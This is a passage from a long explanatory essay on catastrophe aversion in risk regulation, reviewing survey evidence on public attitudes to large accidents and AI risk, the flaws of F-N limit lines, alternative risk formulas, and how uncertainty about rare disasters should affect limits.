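Society can agree on limits in advance, as Kent proposed, only if somebody finds out what people want. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies from 1981 to 2012 in which researchers asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives, as if they were in charge of public safety. Most of the results went against the view, often assumed by experts, that the public is catastrophe averse. Nuclear engineers began to argue for that view in the 1970s, reasoning that the public puts up with everyday hazards but worries about possible catastrophes. Public reaction is still part of the official case for group-risk limits.

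### The disease problem and its successors

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known of these studies in 1981. In it, a disease threatens to kill 600 people, and a health authority can choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Expected deaths are 400 either way, so the first programme is the catastrophe-averse choice, and 72 per cent of participants picked it. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programmes by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved, 78 per cent picked the gamble.

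Dozens of later studies confirmed this reversal. In 2001 the political scientist James Druckman told participants both how many people would be saved and how many would die. Of these participants, 43 per cent chose the certain outcome, compared with 68 per cent when he gave only the number saved and 23 per cent when he gave only the number who would die.

Risk limits are expressed in deaths, so the version about deaths is closer to a regulator's problem. Baruch Fischhoff also considered it the natural version. In 1983 he varied the probability and the number of deaths, which ranged from 100 to 100,000. In every case, at least 70 per cent of participants chose the gamble.

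In problems like these, one option makes some deaths certain, so people may choose the gamble for the chance that nobody dies, even if they don't think large accidents matter less. Questions about accident rates reduce this problem. In the 1984 survey by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, more than 70 per cent of students preferred reducing the rate of single-death accidents to reducing the rate of accidents that kill 300 people, even though the second policy would have cut expected deaths by 10 per cent.

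The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes came closer to isolating the effect of accident size in 1995. They asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident would be worse than the same number in separate Underground accidents. Only 20 per cent said yes, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. When the participants had to assign a fixed safety budget, 23 per cent wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents. This is better evidence than most because the railway and the number of deaths are the same in both cases. Still, 25 separate fatal accidents would suggest a badly run railway, and some people may have been reacting to that.

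### Equal chances for everyone

Two studies from the 1980s got opposite results when they asked people about the choice behind Keeney's conflict. The choice is between the certain death of one anonymous member of a group of 100, which is the catastrophe-averse option, and an independent one in 100 risk of death for each member. In 1982 Hammerton and colleagues put it to 118 people, and 100 approved of the certain death, which seemed to show strong catastrophe aversion. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question later in the decade, 42 of their 53 participants preferred the independent risks.

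Keller and Sarin also devised a problem about 100 islanders and a scarce serum. Without serum, each islander has a 15 per cent chance of dying from a disease. A health officer can either give everyone a small dose, which lowers each person's risk to 10 per cent, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners, which lowers their risk to 5 per cent but leaves the 50 southerners at 15 per cent. Expected deaths are ten under both plans. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

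Equal doses are the more catastrophic choice in the technical sense, as Keeney's result about independent risks implies. But the variance in the number of deaths is only slightly higher, at 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, so a participant could care a good deal about large death tolls and still accept the increase for the sake of fairness. Keller and Sarin also asked which plan was fairer, and people almost always named the one they had chosen. The result is strong evidence that people want to share risks equally, but little evidence of how they would compare the tank of toxic gas with the thousand boilers, because both give every resident the same risk.

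### Estimating the exponent

Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006) and Rheinberger (2010) tried to measure how fast the badness of an accident grows with its deaths. They asked each participant for the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad, then used the answer to build the next question. This produced a series of death tolls equally spaced in badness. If the gaps between the tolls widen, each further death matters less to that person than the one before. Both teams assumed that the badness of d deaths is d to the power γ, and they estimated γ to be below 1 for most participants.

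Rheinberger also ran a road safety experiment in which people chose between policies with different accident rates and death tolls. He estimated γ at 0.84. By that estimate, an accident with six deaths, the most in the experiment, counts as much as about 4.5 accidents with one death each. A limit line based on it would have a slope of about 0.84, less steep than even the neutral British line. However, an estimate from such small accidents should not be extended to a pandemic.

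### French officials and nuclear accidents

In 1991 Hubert and colleagues interviewed 22 high-ranking French public administrators. They asked what probability would make an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths as bad as a one in ten chance of an accident with 10 deaths. An official who weighed only expected deaths would answer one in 100 and one in 1,000. An official who agreed with the Dutch exponent of 2 would answer one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The administrators' actual answers implied strong catastrophe aversion.

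The sample is very small, and Rheinberger and Treich caution that people responsible for local safety may have had other constraints in mind. An official might expect to keep their job after ten small accidents but lose it after one large one. Protecting one's job would be a poor reason for a limit, though officials may also know more than the public about how a large accident overwhelms emergency services. Swedish administrators were more divided when Carlsson and colleagues asked about traffic safety in 2012. About 40 per cent preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40 per cent preferred to prevent small ones, and the rest had no preference. The Swedish public preferred to prevent the frequent accidents that kill one person each.

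In 2006, Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to large accidents in an experiment about the risks of generating power from fossil fuels and nuclear reactors. The experiment included nuclear accidents that could kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Participants paid attention to how many people an accident would kill and largely ignored its probability, as engineers had expected of the public. Their choices are less clearly a judgement about bunching, because someone who ignores probabilities is not comparing risks with equal expected deaths.

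The table converts the main results to a common measure, the share of people who gave the catastrophe-averse answer.

| Study | Choice | Catastrophe-averse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | disease problem, lives saved | 72% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | disease problem, deaths | 22% |
| Druckman | disease problem, both numbers | 43% |
| Fischhoff | certain deaths or a gamble | 30% or less |
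| Slovic and colleagues | prevent 300-death or single-death accidents | under 30% |
| Hammerton and colleagues | one certain death or 100 small risks | 85% |
| Keller and Sarin | the same choice, repeated | at most 21% |
| Keller and Sarin | serum for the islanders | 2% |
| Jones-Lee and Loomes | one Underground accident or several | 20% |
| Carlsson and colleagues | traffic accidents, administrators only | about 40% |

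Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results and classify 13 as catastrophe accepting, three as averse and three as mixed. They call the findings "somewhat blurry" but conclude that most participants did not want regulators to adopt catastrophe-averse policies on risks to life. The count gives a study of 22 officials the same weight as one of several hundred students, so the exact tally matters less than the lack of general support for a penalty.

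### Why people might mind small accidents more

One explanation is numbing. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people became less sensitive to the number of lives a programme would save as the number at risk rose. If people react to deaths in the same way, 1,000 deaths seem less than ten times as bad as 100. Other research suggests that people care less about helping when they know how many others they cannot save.

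Blame may also influence these choices. Rheinberger's participants said afterwards that they would hold a planner accountable for many small accidents but would regard a rare large one as a random event. That attitude might not apply to a disaster caused by an AI model, because the public could probably trace it to one company's decision to release the model.

People also judge a death toll against others they have seen. In 2009 Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara showed participants different patterns of death tolls before giving them the disease problem, which changed their choices. Opinions about large disasters may therefore shift after a pandemic or a war, without any new argument about how much each death should count.

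In choices about money, most people give small probabilities too much weight, which should make rare catastrophes seem worse. But Rheinberger and Treich think other psychological factors probably outweigh this effect when lives are at stake.

Dread could explain why the nuclear experiment had a different result from the road experiment. Drivers have some control over their risk and see crashes often, whereas a reactor accident is rare and its victims can do little to prevent it. But if dread is the reason, it applies to the technology as a whole, which could justify a lower limit line for reactors or AI but not a steeper one.

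All these choices were hypothetical, and the researchers usually told people to ignore what the policies would cost. Most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Four of the 19 results involve more, and three of those also show acceptance, including one from Sunstein with up to 200 million deaths. Numbing would be strongest at that scale, so those answers are the hardest to treat as considered judgements.

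### A risk shared with everyone in the room

Laboratory experiments with money avoid hypothetical choices, but they replace deaths with small losses. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, gave 91 people in Rome, mostly students, €20 each and a 5 per cent chance of losing it. In one condition, a separate draw decided whether each person lost the money; in the other, a single draw decided for everyone. Participants offered an average of €2.21 to remove the individual risk and €1.92 to remove the shared one, although each person's chance of losing was the same in both.

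The difference is 13 per cent, though the paper reports it slightly carelessly, giving 99 degrees of freedom for a test that should have 90 with 91 people. The result points in the same direction as a 2014 experiment, in which people paid more to insure against independent losses than against losses that would hit everybody together. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that people take some comfort in sharing a misfortune. That comfort makes sense for a person who has lost €20, but it is a weak reason for a government to tolerate a disaster that kills the people who share it.

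### How much AI risk people say they would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on a survey he helped conduct, which asked 933 Australians about catastrophic risk from AI. About 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

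That refusal is striking because, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would give up only about five months of life expectancy by accepting the 1 per cent risk, and would gain almost 20 years. Jones's planner would accept a risk far above 1 per cent for a large enough gain in lifespan. The Australians who refused may care about other people or humanity's future, may not have believed in the benefits, or may have objected to making such a trade at all.

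None of these answers shows catastrophe aversion in the strict sense, because the questions did not compare a large disaster with smaller ones that had the same expected deaths. A neutral planner could also support a ten-year delay that removed a 4.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The survey's best-known result, that 94 per cent want AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, has the same limitation. Noetel says that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that of flying, and compares this to five airliners crashing every day. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full aircraft a day. This comparison assumes that one possible catastrophe is as bad as a steady series of crashes with the same expected deaths.

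Experts' forecasts are well above the level of risk that half the Australians refused to accept. In a study described by UQ News (2026), AI experts assessed 24 categories of risk and judged five more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years, even if developers and governments took pragmatic precautions. "Catastrophic" could include financial harm or an authoritarian takeover, so the forecasts are not probabilities of mass death.

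American polls have asked about pauses and competition instead of probabilities. Public First surveyed Americans for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, and the Russian state news agency Sputnik published some of the results in *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026). Of those surveyed, 78 per cent saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 per cent considered this almost certain. Asked to choose, 43 per cent would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37 per cent would take the risk to stay ahead. Forty-eight per cent supported a pause in developing more advanced systems, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue. That week, two Anthropic employees had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10 per cent, which may have affected the answers.

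The same month, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

Yet few people treat the threat as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. It explains this partly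 by saying that people are reluctant to think about death and have nothing in their own lives to compare with extinction. These results fit the idea of numbing, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that voters doubt politicians can do much about the danger.

### Whether a regulator should follow these preferences

AI policy experts are divided on whether the public's behaviour should set risk limits. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Basing risk thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday activities, such as driving, scored −0.02, while expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6. Asking the public for input scored 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic institutions, and some participants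 warned that most people lack the necessary technical knowledge.

The warning is reasonable for questions such as how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. It applies less to whether 1,000 deaths together are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, which an engineer is no better qualified to answer than anyone else. The public bears the risk and pays for the precautions, and cost-benefit analysis already relies on what people will pay for their own safety. A regulator who overrode the public's views on large accidents would need to explain why it should still rely on their views about their own safety.

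Everyday behaviour is also a poor guide because people can fail to prevent a catastrophe that they all want to avoid. In a 2008 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, groups of six received €40 each and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group raised less than €120, there was a 90 per cent chance that all its members would lose whatever they had left. If everyone had paid €2 a round, each would have kept €20 for certain, but only five of the ten groups reached the target. When other researchers let players communicate, far more groups succeeded. The failures therefore don't show that the players accepted the loss.

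Survey answers avoid that problem but have others. A regulator cannot follow both the 72 per cent who chose certainty in the disease problem and the 78 per cent who chose the gamble, because both versions of the problem offered the same programmes. One solution is to look at the reasons behind the answers. Wanting to give every islander the same dose is a moral view that people could defend after reflection, so a regulator has good grounds to respect it. The grounds for respecting numbing are weaker, because few people would defend the claim that a death matters less when many others die at the same time.

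But that approach also limits how far supporters of a penalty can rely on public opinion. Most surveys support a slope below 1, which would permit more large accidents than a neutral line, so regulators bound by surveys would not adopt a penalty. Regulators who may set aside answers that seem to come from numbing should be equally willing to set aside answers that seem to come from dread. Supporters would then have to justify a slope of 2 by explaining why deaths are worse when they happen together, not by citing the public's supposed horror of large accidents.

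A more useful survey for AI would ask people to compare disasters of very different sizes, such as 60 deaths and 60 million, while keeping expected deaths equal. It would describe each option in terms of both deaths and survivors, and include the cost of prevention. Participants would also need time to discuss and revise their answers.

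## Which formula should express a penalty

Anyone who accepts a penalty on large disasters must still write it as a rule that passes some systems and fails others. The usual rule is a limit line with a slope above 1, such as the Dutch 10⁻³/N². Such a line can fail one system and pass another with much larger disasters and almost the same expected deaths.

### How a steep line can pass the worse system

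Suppose system A can have only one kind of accident, which kills ten people and has a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. System B can have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its F-N curve just touches the Dutch line at each of those numbers.

| Deaths (N) | Limit for N or more | A, N or more | B, N or more | B, exactly N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
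| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

A fails by 10 per cent and B passes, so a regulator who adopted the line to penalize large accidents has rejected the system without them. Both systems have expected deaths of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, but B can kill a hundred times as many people at once. This difference appears if we multiply each accident's frequency by the square of its deaths and add the results. A then scores 0.0011 and B scores 0.00298, about 2.7 times as much.

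Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) restate the argument in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. A system passes if v, the largest ratio of its frequency F(n) to the limit C(n) at any number of deaths n, is at most 1. A's largest ratio is 1.1 and B's is 1.0, so A fails and B passes, regardless of the rest of their curves. A regulator who compares designs this way picks the one with the smallest v, which is a minimax rule because it minimizes a maximum.

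The maximum in this minimax rule is the highest ratio of frequency to limit, which need not occur at the largest disaster. For A, it occurs at ten deaths. So the rule doesn't necessarily protect against the largest disaster, although people often defend minimax rules as protection against the worst case.

Neutral lines have the same fault. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that two systems can both just meet the line 10⁻²/N although one has 7.5 times the expected deaths of the other. The riskier system's curve follows the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths, while the other system can have accidents of only one size.

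The order of regulators' decisions can make this worse. Rheinberger and Treich describe a two-step procedure in which regulators first discard every option that fails the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Regulators would therefore discard A before learning whether it was cheaper than B.

### Two failures that add up to a pass

Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious fault. Two systems that are each exactly at their limits should also be exactly at the limit when a regulator assesses them together and adds the two limits, but lines do not guarantee this.

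In Evans and Høj's example, the limit for each system is 1/N. One system kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 a year and the other kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01, so the ratio of frequency to limit is exactly 1 for both. The combined limit is 2/N. At 10 deaths, the combined frequency is 0.11 against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55, and at 100 deaths the ratio is 0.5. Together, the systems seem to have almost half their allowance left, even though each is at its own limit.

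If both frequencies rise by 80 per cent, each system fails on its own, with a ratio of 1.8, but the pair passes with a ratio of 0.99. The two systems come closest to the line at different numbers of deaths, so when they are merged, the margin left by one offsets the other's excess. A limit on expected deaths, which start at one a year for each system and two for the pair, gives the same answer whether the systems are assessed separately or together.

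### Three other rules

Evans and Verlander would instead minimize expected disutility, or average harm. With a penalty, this is the risk integral from HSE's screening tools, which multiplies the frequency of accidents of each size N by Nᵃ and adds up the results. The regulator compares this total with a threshold. Any exponent a above about 1.004 makes B worse than A.

With an exponent of 2 and a threshold of 10⁻³, this rule agrees with the Dutch line for any system that has a single accident size. It is stricter for every other system, because it counts all the accidents instead of only the worst point on the curve. A exceeds the threshold by 10 per cent and B is three times over it. A regulator who thought this too strict could raise the threshold to 10⁻², which would pass a system whose curve followed the line from 10 to 1,000 deaths. But that would also allow a plant whose accidents all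 kill ten people to have them ten times as often as before. A regulator who replaces the line therefore has to choose a new threshold as well as an exponent.

This rule also shows what an exponent implies in money. Høj values one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With an exponent of 2, an accident with 1,000 deaths costs 7 trillion francs instead of 7 billion. With an exponent of 3, it costs 7,000 trillion, although the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents instead of using a steep slope to represent them.

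Dutch engineers proposed a rule based on the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the yearly number of deaths varies around its average. As TU Delft presents it, expected deaths plus kσ must not exceed 100β for a whole country. The constant k is usually 3, and β is a policy factor, larger for activities that people choose and benefit from. For accidents this rare, σ is almost exactly the square root of the expected squared deaths. Expected deaths plus 3σ is 0.100 for A and 0.164 for B.

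The proposal also derives the Dutch slope. Suppose a country has 1,000 independent installations, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. The national σ is then about N√(1000p). With a β of 0.03, the national limit is 3, so 3σ can be at most 3 if we ignore the much smaller expected deaths. This means p can be at most 10⁻³/N², which is the Dutch line. In this derivation, the exponent of 2 comes from using the standard deviation as the measure, and nobody has to judge that an accident with ten times the deaths is a hundred times as bad.

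But the derivation works only if each installation has one accident size. A thousand copies of B would each satisfy the line, yet together they would score about 5.3 nationally, above the limit of 3.

Using the standard deviation can also give absurd answers when disasters are likely. An even chance of ten deaths has a mean of 5 and a σ of 5, so it scores 20. Ten certain deaths have no variation and score 10, so the rule ranks them as the better option. This doesn't matter for chemical plants, whose accidents are rare, but it makes the formula a poor general definition of catastrophe aversion.

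A cap on maximum deaths is the simplest rule. If the cap is 500, A passes and B fails, and if it is 1,000, both pass. The regulator doesn't need to know how often accidents happen, but this means the cap treats A the same whether its accident happens every year or once in 91,000 years. Flanders and Hong Kong avoid this by combining their caps with a sloped line.

| Rule | A | B | What the regulator needs |
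|---|---|---|---|
| Line 10⁻³/N², worst ratio | 1.1 (fails) | 1.0 (passes) | frequency of N or more deaths; height and slope |
| Expected deaths | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | frequency of each accident size; threshold |
| Expected disutility, a = 1.5 | 0.00035 | 0.00044 | the same, plus an exponent |
| Expected disutility, a = 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | the same, plus an exponent |
| Expected deaths + 3σ | 0.100 | 0.164 | frequency of each size; k; national limit; number of sites and links between them |
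| Cap on deaths | 10 | 1,000 | largest possible accident; cap |

Sometimes the available data determine which formula can be used. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Risk of High-Danger Industries in China from 2004 to 2016*, thought the standard-deviation rule reasonable but could not use it, because Chinese statistics gave only the total accidents and deaths in each of four severity classes, which start at 1, 3, 10 and 30 deaths. They instead multiplied the deaths in these classes by 1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9. With those weights, B is only about 2 per cent worse than A. The weights also stop rising at 30 deaths, so each death in a disaster that kills 60 million people would count the same as each death in one that kills 60.

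### Bedford's two parameters

Engineers have usually called the exponent in these formulas a measure of risk aversion. *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* (Bedford, 2013) shows that the usual disutility function is averse to disasters but neutral towards risk, and that it ignores uncertainty about how often accidents happen. Suppose one engineer knows that an accident has a frequency of 10⁻⁵, while another thinks 10⁻⁶ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ are equally likely. The average frequency is the same for both engineers, so the expected disutility is too, whatever the exponent.

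Bedford proposes a family of functions with one parameter for aversion to disasters and another for aversion to risk. These functions do respond to uncertainty about frequencies. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, describes an earlier version of Bedford's approach that helps explain the distinction between the two aversions. This version counts accidents of each size separately and assigns a disutility to having one of them, two of them and so on. If accidents are so rare that two almost never happen in the same year, the total reduces to frequency times Nᵃ, and the exponent expresses only how much worse a larger accident is.

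Over a longer period, repeated accidents matter too. A thousand sites, each with an accident frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, would have one accident per century on average. The second engineer thinks the average is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per century. If the planner squares the number of accidents in a century, for example, the expected score is 2 for the known frequency and about 2.8 for the uncertain one. To use such a function, a regulator has to choose a second parameter and state how uncertain each frequency is, which is harder than giving a best estimate.

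### What counts as one system

All these rules require deciding what to assess as one system, or owners can evade them by dividing a system into smaller parts. Suppose a site has ten storage units, each with a 10⁻⁷ yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people. Each unit is exactly on the Dutch line, but the whole site is over it by a factor of ten, so the owner could pass by registering the units as separate businesses.

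Expected disutility does not close this loophole by itself. Each unit scores 10⁻³, which just passes, while the site scores 10⁻². The regulator has to set a total and divide it among the parts. In TU Delft's formula, the height of each site's line is inversely proportional to the number of sites, so each of ten parts would get a tenth of the allowance. The actual Dutch line did not adjust for the number of sites. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that the authorities developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazard sites, whatever their size.

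Limiting the risk of each small unit can also favour the option with the higher total risk. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre transport routes under the Dutch limit per kilometre. Every kilometre of the first is exactly at the limit, while one kilometre of the second is at five times the limit and the rest carry little risk. The second route fails, even though its total risk is roughly a fifth of the first's.

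Jongejan would set a national total and give more of it to the routes where reducing risk is expensive. Because those costs are hard to estimate, he suggests using each route's share of the hazardous material transported, adjusted for how dangerous the material is, as a rough substitute. In his invented road network, the busiest route gets 36 per cent of a national allowance of 1.5/N². Any such division also determines who pays. *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) describes models of group risk as ways to distribute social costs, such as the cost of safety measures or of leaving land unused.

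AI developers could split their risks without intending to if a limit applies to one decision at a time, as the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues discuss would. Ten models that each carried the same risk as one storage unit would all pass the Dutch line, although the company as a whole would not. If one model already gives an attacker all the help that an attack needs, a second model that does the same adds very little risk, so it would easily pass a limit on the increase in risk from each model. A developer could also stay within such a limit by making a series of small updates, even if their combined increase exceeded it.

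Adding up the separate risks is not enough if the models can fail together. Jonkman and colleagues note that the Dutch flood of 1953 caused about 140 breaches across roughly ten of today's dike-ring areas. Similarly, the ten models might share a flaw that causes all ten disasters at once. There would then be a 10⁻⁷ chance of 1,000 deaths, which exceeds the line by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Expected deaths would stay the same, but expected squared deaths would rise from 0.01 to 0.1. A regulator who wanted to penalize large disasters would therefore need to know how the models' failures are linked as well as how risky each model is.

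### Lines as a first check

Jongejan doubts that anyone can derive limit lines from expected utility theory, but he thinks they can still be practical tools for roughly balancing safety against other interests. An inspector can see on the graph which size of accident breaks the limit, and a critic can check the result without a weighting formula. One can also read the line as a separate limit for each number of deaths. A then fails because accidents with ten or more deaths are too frequent, and B's larger accidents don't affect that result. This is a coherent defence of the line as a set of prohibitions, but it doesn't justify using the line to decide which of two systems is worse.

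The mistakes may also be small compared with the errors in the estimates. If all accidents kill between 10 and 1,000 people, two systems with the same worst ratio on the Dutch line can differ in expected squared deaths by a factor of at most about ten. Jonkman and colleagues report that the results of Dutch risk analyses varied by orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the engineer's judgement, until the government prescribed a single model. With that much variation, A's 10 per cent excess means little, and even the 2.7-fold gap between A and B would be hard to establish.

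Jonkman and colleagues used the worst-ratio method to rank Dutch dike rings by flood risk. The eight highest-ranked areas were the same with a slope of 1 as with a slope of 2, though their order changed somewhat. This offers limited reassurance because they assumed that the number of deaths in a flood follows an exponential distribution everywhere. For curves of that shape, the worst ratio on a line of slope 2 is always about 27 per cent of the expected squared deaths divided by the line's height, so the worst ratio and the expected squared deaths must rank the areas identically. The two methods can give different rankings when the curves have different shapes, as those of A and B do.

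A regulator could therefore use the Dutch line to decide which systems need the full calculation, which sums over all accident sizes. Suppose the actual limit is 10⁻³ in expected squared deaths, and accidents kill between 10 and 1,000 people. Any system above the line exceeds that limit, and any system below about a tenth of the line meets it, so only the systems in between need the full calculation. A would fail the first check, and B would fail the full calculation.

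## Whether uncertainty about rare disasters justifies stricter limits

Both the limit line and the full calculation need a frequency for each size of accident, and analysts know least about the frequencies of the largest ones. Some people conclude that a regulator should be stricter about large accidents even if every death counts equally. Whether that follows depends on what is wrong with the estimate. The accident record may be too short to contain the worst events, the analysis may contain a mistake, or the evidence may be too thin to support any one probability. A regulator could respond by making the limit line steeper, adding a safety margin to the estimate, or paying for better evidence.

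### Disasters missing from the record

Suppose an industry has one fatal accident a year on average, and the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths is 1/Nᵇ. The exponent b describes the accidents, unlike the slope of a limit line, which a regulator chooses. If b is low, the distribution has a fat tail, so frequency falls slowly as the death toll rises. The table assumes that no accident can kill more than eight billion people. Its second column gives the death toll that accidents reach or exceed once a century on average, which is roughly the largest that a century of records would contain.

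| Exponent b | Death toll reached once a century | Expected deaths a year, accidents up to that size | Expected deaths a year, all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 316 | 8.6 | 474 |

When b is 1.5, a century of records captures most of the expected deaths. When b is 0.8, it misses about 98 per cent of them, so an analyst who averaged the record would report about nine deaths a year instead of 474. The figure of 474 also depends on the assumption that the worst possible accident would kill eight billion people. If it would kill eight million, expected deaths would be 116 a year.

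A neutral planner should use the figure that includes the tail. This makes her stricter with the industry, but she still counts each death once. She would need a steeper line only to cancel an error that grew with the number of deaths. Suppose analysts assume that b is 1.5 when it is really 0.8. They then understate the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths by a factor of N^0.7, which is 126 for 1,000 deaths and about 16,000 for a million. The planner could cancel this error by holding the analysts' estimates to a line with a slope of 1.7, but the slope should go back to 1 once they correct their curve.

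The economist Martin Weitzman drew a more radical conclusion from fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which considered catastrophes with no known upper limit on the damage. People have to infer the spread of possible outcomes from limited observations, so they cannot rule out that it is much wider than it looks. Allowing for this turns even a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal curve, into a fat-tailed one. Weitzman combined the fat-tailed distribution with a standard utility function in which outcomes become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then infinite, however many observations there are.

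He called this result the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he had to set a floor under consumption, based on what society would pay to avoid the end of civilization, and the answer depends heavily on that floor. He described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" but acknowledged that it might freeze all progress if people took it too literally. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible "nightmare scenarios" but considered climate change more worrying.

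Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite. It stays finite if probabilities fall faster than losses grow. In one of his examples, each further tenfold drop in consumption is about 316 times less likely and 32 times as bad, so it adds about a tenth as much to the expected loss as the previous drop, and the total is finite. In another, each further drop is 100 times less likely but 316 times as bad, so the total grows without limit. Nordhaus examined two databases of past collapses in consumption, and their tails did not seem fat enough for the second case.

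Nordhaus also objected to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. If it were, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem also doesn't model a choice between policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best.

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, sorted the criticisms into three groups: the theorem may be irrelevant to the choice of policy, the tails may not be fat, or the utility function may be wrong. In a working paper with the same title, he judged that the first two were formally valid. Rheinberger and Treich add that he proposed a framework in which catastrophes contribute less to welfare loss. Weitzman (2011) told critics that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities.

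A limit on deaths avoids the infinity, because an accident can't kill more people than there are. The planner in the table still has to guess the tail and the ceiling, neither of which she has ever observed. Research can help her even without new accidents to count. Weitzman gives the example of genetically modified crops, whose genes might escape into the wild. Nature has already tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years, so there is some reason to think that an escaped gene would not spread catastrophically. A reason like this makes the tail thinner, which a steeper limit line does not do.

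### When the analysis may be wrong

Another problem arises when an analyst reports a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

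In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Multiplying these two chances gives a second term of one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. The table applies the same assumptions to other reports.

| Reported probability | Corrected probability |
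|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Physicists also make errors when the stakes are high. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* makes a similar objection to a physicist's estimate that the chance of a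 black-hole disaster at CERN was less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for a flawed argument tends to raise a very low risk estimate, because when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They accept that the correction can lower a high estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is only 1 per cent. The corrected figure is 7.3 per cent.

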